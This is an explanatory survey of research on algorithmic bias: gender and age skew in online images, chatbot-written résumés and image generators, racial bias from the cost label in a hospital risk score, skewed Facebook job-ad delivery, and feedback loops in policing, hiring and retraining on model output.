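*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared gender bias in pictures and text by placing the same 2,986 words from both on a scale from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). The average was 0.14 in Google Images and 0.03 in text from Google News. For 685 occupations matched to the census, the average was 0.15 in pictures, 0.08 in the census and about zero in text. On this scale, 0.08 corresponds to 54% men and 0.15 to 57.5%.

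Much of the difference between images and text may arise because a photograph of a doctor nearly always suggests a gender, while a writer can mention a doctor without indicating one. The sizes of the text scores are harder to compare than their directions, because the scores are not shares of people. The researchers stretched them so that the most female word scored −1 and the most male word scored 1.

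These results partly support both sides of the stereotype dispute. Pictures correctly show men as the majority across these occupations but exaggerate the size of that majority. The age gap found online does not exist in the workforce as a whole.

### What searching does to people's beliefs

In the 2025 paper, Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether such pictures influence the people who see them. One group of Americans searched Google Images for pictures of occupations, recorded the gender of the person in each picture and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. A control group searched for things like apples and guitars before estimating ages for the same occupations. In all, 459 people completed the task.

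In the control group, people who thought an occupation was mostly female put its average age 2.15 years lower. This gap was 0.84 years larger among people who had searched for pictures of occupations, which is a better estimate of the effect of searching than the figure in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025). An expert quoted there said that searching widens the perceived age gap by 5.46 years, but that is the difference between the age estimates of people who had uploaded a picture of a woman and those of people who had uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose their own pictures, so the difference may partly reflect associations they already had.

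The 5.46-year figure is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to the control group. People who found a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the control group's, and people who found a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher, a difference of only 2.39 years. The paper describes the 5.46-year figure as holding the occupation constant, but the figure may partly reflect differences between the occupations for which people found pictures of women and those for which they found pictures of men.

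The control group also gave the ideal age for a new employee in each occupation. The more strongly they associated an occupation with men, the higher the age they gave, with a correlation of 0.58 across 54 occupations. These people had not searched for pictures of occupations, so they already had this preference. Some of the correlation may come from real differences between the jobs, which included fashion model and chief executive officer.

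The 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues included a similar experiment with 423 people and added a group that searched for written descriptions in Google News. People who searched for pictures associated occupations more strongly with one gender than the other groups did, by 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. This average effect was small, but the effect was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after picture searches.

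### From a name to a résumé score

To test a chatbot for the same assumption about age, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a model used in ChatGPT, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Most requests gave an occupation and one of 32 names. The researchers had matched the women's and men's names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, candidates with women's names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience than candidates with men's names.

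The model then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. After adjustment for occupation and name, each year of age raised the score by about 0.04 points. This increase was 0.04 points per year larger for men. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

The association between women and youth therefore appears in search results, in the way language models represent words, in invented résumés and in the scores. Its average effect on the scores is tiny, since a difference of 1.6 years at 0.04 points per year comes to 0.06 points out of 100. The gap between men's and women's scores is larger for older applicants. Between the ages of 30 and 60, a man's score would rise by 1.2 points more than a woman's.

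Finding the association at each step does not prove that one step caused the next. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* notes that AI companies keep their training methods secret, which makes the source of a bias nearly impossible to trace. In the same article, Guilbeault criticises companies for relying on filters that block stereotyped output. A filter that looks for sexist statements would miss the bias in these résumés, because a later date of birth for a woman is plausible in any single résumé and the pattern appears only across many.

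The scoring step also did not use matched inputs, because the résumés differed in experience as well as in name, and an employer may have good reason to value experience. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini identical profiles with different names, it slightly favoured women. The clearest bias in the résumé experiment is therefore in what the model invented. An applicant who asks a chatbot to draft a résumé might notice a wrong date of birth but miss wording that makes her sound less experienced.

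### Image generators

Several research teams have compared the output of image generators with labour statistics. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial generators with 75 gender-neutral descriptions of people at work. Contreras works for Aymara, whose testing software the study used.

| Type of occupation | Men among US workers | Men in generated images |
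|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81% | 93% |
| Neither | 50% | 68% |
| Stereotypically female | 17% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes. The first row supports this, but in the last row the pictures of stereotypically female jobs include more men than the actual workforce, which makes them slightly less stereotyped. A general shift towards men fits all three rows better.

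In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. Even for occupations that mostly employ women, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. In one version's pictures, 22% of social workers were women, compared with 82% in reality. Newer versions were not consistently better. Across all occupations, the share of men was 77.0% in the oldest version, then 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1% in the later ones.

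In some of these comparisons, the size of the error depends on which official job category researchers match to a word. Gupta and Brown assumed that 46% of "cleaners" are women, but the figure is about 29% for janitors and 89% for housekeeping cleaners. The models showed 8 to 20% women, which is below all three figures.

Recent commercial image generators can default to opposite genders. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two generators four neutral prompts, such as "a person". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 94% women, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 71% men. Software classed about 96% of the people from both as white. Small changes in wording could reverse the majority gender. GPT Image 1.5 produced 99% men for "a human being" but 73% women for "someone".

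Balestri does not report ages separately for women and men, but the averages for GPT Image 1.5 fit the pattern in online pictures. The average apparent age was 33.7 for the prompt "a human being" and 29.0 for "someone", and the other two prompts fell in between on both age and the share of women. Google's model does not fit, because the prompts that produced the most women also produced the oldest people. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Digital Mirror*. They examined pictures of occupations that two generators made in 2024 and identified youthfulness and smiling as the main features that set women apart. In pictures from OpenAI's DALL·E 3, 67% of women smiled, compared with 28% of men.

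Generated people also tend to be unusually good-looking. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 550 Americans rated real and generated faces. They rated faces from all 23 generators in the comparison as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale, although no prompt had asked for attractive people. Software that predicts attractiveness also gave higher scores to faces from prompts with "White" than to faces from prompts with "Black". The software may itself be biased, but this gap was much larger for generated faces than for photographs.

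In another experiment, 570 people rated job candidates, some of whom had generated faces. People who had seen these faces advanced 72.5% of a fixed set of real candidates to an interview, while people who had seen only real faces advanced 77.4%. The researchers had picked especially attractive generated faces, so typical ones might have a smaller effect.

### Whether a dataset should mirror the world

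Comparing online pictures with census data treats the current workforce as the standard, but pictures should not always match it. About 8% of American firefighters are women. Someone illustrating a report on the profession might want pictures that reflect this, while a school making careers posters might want to show equal numbers of women and men. Neither target would be enough for a hiring model, because the people who hold a job now are not necessarily those who would do it best.

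The workforce has no systematic age gap between women and men, so images that matched it would show them as about equally old, much as images of an equal society would. A developer can therefore correct the age gap in online images without deciding whether data should describe present conditions or an equal society. The developer does have to decide this when correcting the gender of firefighters in images, because most firefighters are men.

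A model trained on data that matches the census can still produce output that doesn't. Gupta and Brown use figures in which women make up 48% of American scientists. A generator that always drew the more likely gender would show only male scientists, for the same reason that an accurate classifier can predict the most common answer too often. The four versions of Stable Diffusion showed 82 to 99% men, although skewed training pictures could also explain this.

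An auditor cannot tell from a generator's overall percentage of men whether it matches labour statistics or shows equal numbers of men and women in every job. Men make up an average of 49% of real workers across Contreras's three types of occupation, so either approach would produce about the same percentage. Runway's Gen-4, which produced the lowest share of men at 46.7%, could be close to either target on that figure alone, so an auditor has to compare the results for each occupation.

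## Measuring systems in use: a health-care score and job advertisements

Comparing a model's output with census data shows how the output differs from the real population, but not what happens to people once an organisation relies on the model. That requires records from a system in use. Researchers have obtained them for a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care and for the job advertisements that Facebook showed its users. The team studying the score worked with a hospital's internal data, while the team studying Facebook bought advertisements as an ordinary customer.

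### A score for choosing patients

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used products, Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

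A large academic hospital gave the researchers the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers also knew what the software predicted, and they had the insurance claims it used to calculate the scores, as well as the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. Optum had no part in the study, and the researchers first contacted the company after finishing their analysis.

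The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If their scores were above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them. The features included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, which served as a proxy for how much care the patient would need.

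### Equal on cost, unequal on health

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, they should have been about equally sick.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
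| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients at the threshold for automatic selection. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. But Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same costs, so a developer who tested the software on the label it was trained to predict would have found it accurate for both groups.

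Both results follow from a difference in spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As an invented example, if each condition cost $5,000 a year for a white patient and $4,000 for a Black patient, a correct prediction of $20,000 would mean four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient. A model that predicts cost more accurately reproduces this difference more closely.

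Comparing selection rates would also have been misleading, because it does not account for how much sicker the Black patients were. They had an average of 1.9 active conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients. They made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically. An auditor who looked only at this impact ratio might have concluded that the score favoured them.

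The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy because it includes only diagnosed conditions. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate their illnesses. Test results avoid some of this problem, but they exist only for patients who were tested. The two kinds of measure agree, so the gap is unlikely to come from how doctors record diagnoses.

### What changed with a different label

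To test whether the label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models used the same features and training method and differed only in what they predicted. For each model, the table describes the highest-scoring 3% of the patients held back from training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
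|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of the illness. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the choice of label caused the disparity.

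The paper's better-known figure, that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They used the conditions patients turned out to have, which would not be available to any model in advance. The increase from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new label could achieve in practice.

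None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but some may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. Testing that assumption would require an experiment comparing similar patients with and without the extra care.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the hospital case and shows that adding features can make a model worse if the label is biased. A developer should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. For example, patients who live far from a specialist might cost less because they make fewer visits, but be slightly sicker. Including distance would improve predictions of cost and push these patients down the list.

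*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a way to compare possible labels with little data, by measuring how readily a model can learn each label for each group. In the health-cost case, a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. The method still needs someone to supply a better label, so it would not help a company that stores only costs.

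### The maker's response

Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, 2019). It said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. UnitedHealth said the study had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do" (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). UnitedHealth's statement is correct but does not answer the criticism, because hospitals were using the score to find patients who needed care.

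The hospital's data can also be used to test the claim about doctors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those of them with the worst predicted health. Doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias at this hospital.

In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019), the industry analyst Cynthia Burghard pointed out that the study covered a single medical centre and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The article also reports that state officials told the company to stop using the software or provide evidence against the findings.

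The score's maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The replication largely answers the objection that one hospital was unusual, but it does not show how other hospitals used the scores.

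The 84% figure is for an early version, which the company and the researchers planned to develop further. In a 2023 interview, the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that people at the company had genuinely wanted to fix the problem, but he did not report an independent test of a corrected product in hospitals. He had since examined similar software at several other insurers and found that all the algorithms that predicted cost were biased. Most of the organisations had no list of the algorithms they used, so nobody could have checked them systematically.

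### How Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement

A hospital using the health score could compare its predictions with outcomes. Advertisers on Facebook have much less information. They choose an audience, such as all American adults, and set a budget, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the advertisement.

Earlier audits found unequal results but did not fully explain them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, summarises two of them. Amit Datta and colleagues found that women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that advertisements for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men, although the advertiser had not targeted either sex.

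Each time Facebook has space for an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction. The winner depends on the bid, how likely people are to respond, and how relevant Facebook expects the advertisement to be to that user. Suppose, for simplicity, that the platform multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of a click. A job advertisement bids $1 per click, and the predicted chance is 2.2% for men and 1.8% for women, so the advertisement is worth 2.2 cents when the user is a man and 1.8 cents when the user is a woman. If the rival advertisement is always worth 2 cents, every man sees the job advertisement and no woman does. Real auctions have many different rivals, so the result is less extreme, but a small difference in predicted response can still produce a large difference in who sees the job.

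Prices can skew delivery even if the predictions are identical. If other advertisers bid more for women, an advertiser with a small budget will mostly win the auctions for men. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of Facebook's predictions. They spent just over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements.

### Varying the budget and the picture

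To measure how budget affects who sees an advertisement, Ali and colleagues ran the same one with daily budgets from $1 to $50. More than 55% of viewers were men at the lowest budgets, and fewer than 45% were at the highest. The pattern appeared whether they targeted all American users or random groups built from lists of phone numbers. The random groups kept copies of an advertisement from bidding against each other.

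They then kept the budget fixed and varied the content. One advertisement linked to a bodybuilding site and another to a cosmetics site. With a blank picture and no text, the bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience that was 48% male, and the cosmetics advertisement reached one that was 40% male. Adding text and a headline made little difference, but adding pictures raised the male share to more than 75% for bodybuilding and lowered it to less than 10% for cosmetics.

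The skew was there from the start, which suggests that the system did not learn it from women ignoring the bodybuilding picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, while click rates did not change significantly.

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square but software could still read the original picture from the file. Among all American users, the masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 58% male, compared with 44% for the feminine ones. Users could not tell the pictures apart, so their responses cannot explain the difference. Facebook must have classified the pictures automatically and used the result to choose the audience.

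### Jobs and housing

The researchers next advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. All the advertisements ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same competition. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white, while those for janitors reached one that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black.

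Facebook reports the sex of an advertisement's audience but not its race, so Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They then used Facebook's figures for each area to estimate how many people of each race had seen an advertisement. About 10% of views came from outside these areas and had to be left out.

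For the job advertisements, this method cannot fully separate race from place. All the white voters lived around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, and all the Black voters lived elsewhere. If people in one region were more interested in lumber jobs, the difference would look racial. For housing, Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by running each advertisement a second time with the areas reversed. The audiences still ranged from about 51% Black for some advertisements to more than 72% for others. The racial skew is therefore better established for housing than for jobs. The results for sex do not depend on this method.

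### Separating qualifications from skew

An employer might reply that few women have the right experience to be lumberjacks or want the job. If Facebook sends the advertisement to people who are likely to be interested and qualified, a mostly male audience may not be unfair. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of albums, the audience was 80% white for country and 13% white for hip-hop, which they note could reflect people's tastes.

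Imana and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this objection by advertising pairs of similar jobs at two companies with different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. The jobs in each pair required the same qualifications, so a difference in qualifications cannot explain why one advertisement reaches more men.

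On Facebook, the advertisements reached different proportions of men and women, in line with the companies' existing workforces. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. The paired comparison rules out qualifications as the explanation for the differences within the pairs, but not differences in interest, since women may be more likely to click on an advertisement for a company where many women work. It can also miss a skew that both advertisements share. If both reached an audience that was 70% male, the comparison would show no gap, even if half the qualified people were women.

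### Meta's changes and the newest audits

In a 2019 legal settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. This prevented employers from deliberately excluding women, but it did not change the delivery system, which had produced the skew in the experiments without such targeting. Facebook also changed a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, but a later audit found that the new version's audiences were still demographically biased.

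Meta, Facebook's parent company, went further after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. Its Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow differences in sex and estimated race. Until recently, the only outside check was by a reviewer who receives compliance reports under the settlement.

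*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system from the outside, again by buying pairs of advertisements. The system reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The audit also criticises the settlement for measuring success by the number of times users see an advertisement. If 1,000 men see a job advertisement once each and 500 women see it twice each, the two groups have equal numbers of views, although twice as many men have heard about the job. The terms also allow Meta to close a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, which does not give anyone in the other group a better chance of seeing it.

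Advertisers can try to correct the skew by giving each group its own budget, so that the platform cannot shift spending between groups. A simple split leaves out people whose group the platform does not know. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested a split budget that included these people in a real campaign promoting resources for small-business owners. This reduced the skew while limiting the extra cost. But splitting a budget by sex requires targeting by sex, which Facebook forbids for job advertisements. The rule that stops employers from excluding women also stops them from making sure that women see the advertisement, much as deleting the group column made biased ratings harder to correct.

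### What insiders and outsiders could see

The two main studies had almost opposite advantages.

| | Health score | Facebook advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Features and label | Known | Mostly hidden |
| Output | Each patient's score | Audience totals by sex, age and region |
| Race | Hospital records | Estimated from voters' regions |
| Later outcomes | Costs, diagnoses and test results | Clicks, but not job applications or hires |
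| What the researchers could vary | The label, in models they trained themselves | Budget, text, picture and audience, in the live system |

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to one decision and tested a repair, but they could not experiment on the score while the hospital was using it. Ali and colleagues ran controlled experiments on Facebook's live system and showed that the picture in an advertisement changes who sees it. They did not show how Facebook's software had come to associate that picture with men.

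They also could not tell whether Facebook's predictions were wrong. If men are more likely to click on lumber jobs, the predictions may be as accurate as the health score's predictions of cost. The problem would then be that clicks are a poor guide to who should hear about a job. Testing that would require the predictions for individual users and a record of who was qualified, and advertisers receive neither.

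### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination can be easier to prove when software makes a decision than when a person does. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author, also worked on the health-score study.

Their argument is about how to work out what caused a gap between groups. When a manager rejects more women than men, the manager can give a false reason or may not know the real one, and nobody can rerun the decision with one thing changed. To build an algorithm, people have to choose an outcome to predict, a set of possible features and a sample of training data. An investigator with access to these choices can change them one at a time and measure the effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues do not claim that algorithms are objective. They call the people who make these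 choices the "Achilles' heel" of every algorithm, and conclude that regulating algorithms means regulating people.

By changing only the health score's label, Obermeyer and colleagues measured how much of the gap in selection the label had caused. It was much less clear why hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The researchers listed possible reasons, including problems with transport, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but their data could not show how much each contributed.

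Although the bias could be detected, hospitals across the country used the score without noticing it. Obermeyer said that many of the people who bought such software were deeply committed to equity. They could have noticed the problem only by comparing scores with patients' health, and they had no reason to do that because the software predicted cost accurately.

The advertising case supports a weaker version of the argument. Even without access to the software, Ali and colleagues could submit the same advertisement repeatedly and change only a picture. Kline and colleagues needed about 83,000 fictitious applications to measure discrimination by human employers, partly because each employer's decision is a separate event. Closed software can therefore be easier to experiment on than people. But Ali and colleagues could not determine exactly how much the advertiser's choice of picture, Facebook's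 predictions and other companies' bids each contributed to the skewed delivery. When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system discriminated. Ali and colleagues supplied evidence that delivery was skewed, but Facebook still held the records needed to explain why.

The argument therefore holds best where investigators can inspect the data, the label and the objective, and companies rarely have to allow this. Buyers can sometimes insist on access. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) urges hospital leaders to check software for unequal effects before buying it and to demand transparency from vendors, and provides sample contract clauses. Such clauses matter more as the US government narrows its own requirements. A large hospital group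 may be able to negotiate one, but an employer spending $20 a day on Facebook advertisements lacks the bargaining power to do so.

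## Simulations and experiments on feedback into data and human judgement

The studies of the health score and of Facebook's advertisements each measured a system over a limited period, so they could not show whether its bias grows. It might, because organisations retrain models on newer records that earlier decisions helped to produce. Bias can become entrenched in three ways. A decision can determine whose outcomes are observed. A model's output can enter the next model's training data. And people who work with a biased model can adopt its bias and pass it on through the choices and ratings that become labels.

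Most of the evidence on these routes comes from mathematics and computer simulations. Researchers have observed the third route in people, but in experiments rather than at work. Evidence from a real labour market is scarcer still, and consists mainly of one company's past applications, which researchers used to estimate how other screening methods would have performed.

### Records that follow attention

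A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. This problem, called selective labels, makes some errors harder to correct than others. If a model overrates a group, the employer hires its members, sees how they perform and can adjust the model, but if the model underrates a group, the employer hires few of its members and gets little evidence of the mistake.

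Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the problem in policing, where officers discover some offences only in the places they patrol. They represented the police record as an urn, with a red ball for each recorded incident in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers an incident there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

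Suppose the two areas have the same true crime rate, and one patrol in ten discovers an incident. For historical reasons, the record starts with 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The police send out 1,000 patrols per round, divided in proportion to the record. In the first round, 600 patrols in A discover 60 incidents and 400 patrols in B discover 40. The table shows the average result over three rounds, with and without a correction that Ensign and colleagues propose.

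| | Record, uncorrected (A, B) | A's share | Record, corrected (A, B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60, 40 | 60% | 60, 40 | 60% |
| Round 1 | 120, 80 | 60% | 84, 64 | 57% |
| Round 2 | 180, 120 | 60% | 109, 89 | 55% |
| Round 3 | 240, 160 | 60% | 133, 113 | 54% |

Without the correction, A keeps receiving 60% of the patrols, and the recorded gap grows from 20 incidents to 80. An analyst who compared the old record with the new data would find that they match perfectly.

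In the original urn, which gains at most one ball a day, A's share also depends on chance. It drifts at first and then settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. The share typically ends up within about 5 percentage points of 60% if the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, but typically ends up 20 points away if it starts with 3 and 2. Nothing pulls it towards the true figure of 50% in either case.

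The correction is to discard a share of each area's discovered incidents equal to the area's share of patrols. If 60% of patrols go to A, the police discard 60% of the incidents they discover in A and 40% of those in B. In the first round, this adds 24 incidents from each area to the record, so A's share starts to fall towards 50%. The police need to know only how they divided their patrols, and they don't have to change the prediction software.

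The urn can go further wrong if the true rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime. This can take a very long time. If the two areas start with equal records, B reaches 90% of the total, on average, only after A's record has grown more than three-billion-fold. The process is much faster if the rates differ more or if the software discards old records, as it often does in practice.

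Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because people can report crimes regardless of where police patrol. If reported and discovered incidents count equally and both reflect the true rates, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. If the true rates are equal, the reports gradually remove the starting gap. Runaway feedback is therefore a danger mainly for offences that residents rarely report.

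Drug use is one of these, and Ensign and colleagues simulated it for Oakland, California, with data from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. An urn model in which old balls were removed eventually sent every patrol to the first area, when sending 61% there would have matched the estimates. With the correction, the model sent close to 61%. The researchers also simulated a year of patrols 300 times with PredPol, a commercial prediction program. Its results varied widely from run to run. The correction centred them on the right split but left much of the variation.

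The simulations assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers stopped and searched people more readily in one area, the correction would not remove that difference from the data, because it adjusts only for where patrols went.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

Discarding records does little to help an employer that has hardly any records of a group. The employer can instead interview some applicants partly to find out how good they are. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared this approach with ordinary supervised learning, using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the basis of their résumés.

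Both models predicted whether an applicant would end up being hired if interviewed. The supervised model picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring model picked those with the highest value of

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

Uncertainty is greatest for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 15% with an uncertainty of 6 points. Their scores are 23.9 and 26.8, so the second gets the interview. Once the company has interviewed more people like the second applicant, the uncertainty might fall to 2 points. If the prediction stayed at 15%, the score would drop to 18.9, and the model would stop favouring such applicants.

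The researchers trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and had them choose among applicants from 2018 and 2019, adding new outcomes after every 100 applicants.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Selected applicants who would be hired | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

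Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Compared with recruiters, the supervised model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model's features, their share of its interviews fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

An estimated 27% of the exploring model's choices would have been hired, compared with 32% of the supervised model's. The paper argues that a company need not trade diversity for quality. This holds when the exploring model is compared with the recruiters, who did much worse than either model, but less clearly when it is compared with the supervised model, at least over the 16 months tested. In theory, exploration gives better results over a longer period, as the model learns from the people it tries out.

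The two estimates also face the selective-labels problem. Nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done, so the researchers inferred it from similar applicants who were. This is valid only if recruiters were not rejecting people for good reasons missing from the data. Some evidence suggests they weren't, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those selected by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those selected by lenient ones.

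No applicant got an interview because of either model. The models could learn only from the applicants they picked whom recruiters had also interviewed, so they might behave differently in live use. The label was the company's hiring decision, which may carry its interviewers' bias. Job performance would be a better label, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating.

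Exploration does not guarantee a lasting change in who gets interviews. As uncertainty shrinks, the exploring model relies more on its predictions, so under-represented applicants keep their larger share of interviews only if they do well enough in them. A company that never explores cannot find out how well these applicants would do.

Supervised screening does not always reduce a disadvantaged group's chances compared with human screening. Both models selected more women than the recruiters did. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated résumé screening with a simple language model cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds. This result from actual recruitment is some evidence against entrenchment, but the study did not follow the system through repeated retraining.

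### Training on the output of earlier models

A model's output can also become training data directly. Developers use models to label examples, and they collect web pages that contain generated text and images. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated both cases with chains of models.

In the first kind of chain, each classifier learned from labels that its predecessor had assigned. On two collections of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations, and the classifiers treated two artificial groups less and less equally. Each classifier still had nearly 100% accuracy and almost perfect fairness when measured against its predecessor's labels, so a developer would have needed to keep the original labels to notice the decline.

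In the second kind of chain, the researchers trained each image generator on the previous generator's images. With photographs of celebrities, the gender group they treated as the minority eventually disappeared from the generated images. Results differed for other collections. In one set of coloured digits, the images converged on a shape like an 8, but both groups survived. The images lost variety in every case, but the researchers could not easily predict which group would be worse affected.

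A group can vanish from the data even if each generative model makes only a modest error. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the real data, and its share of each model's output is four-fifths of its share of that model's training data. If every model after the first learns only from the previous model's output, the group's share falls to 8%, then 6.4%, and after ten generations to about 1%. If half of each training set is still real data, the share levels off at about 6.7%, because the real data keeps adding examples of the group.

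Wyllie and colleagues also found that mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline. In another test, they chose each batch of training examples so that groups and labels appeared in more equal numbers. This usually reduced unfairness, but not in a collection of faces each labelled as one of seven races, because the first generator had produced too few faces of people who were not white to choose from.

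Retraining on model output need not amplify bias. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found that amplification depends on how closely a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. If 80% of the nurses in a collection of stories are women, a model that writes about a female nurse 80% of the time leaves the proportion unchanged, whereas a model that always chooses the likelier option raises it to 100% in one step. Researchers measure the same exaggeration within a single training run, but here it also enters the next model's training data.

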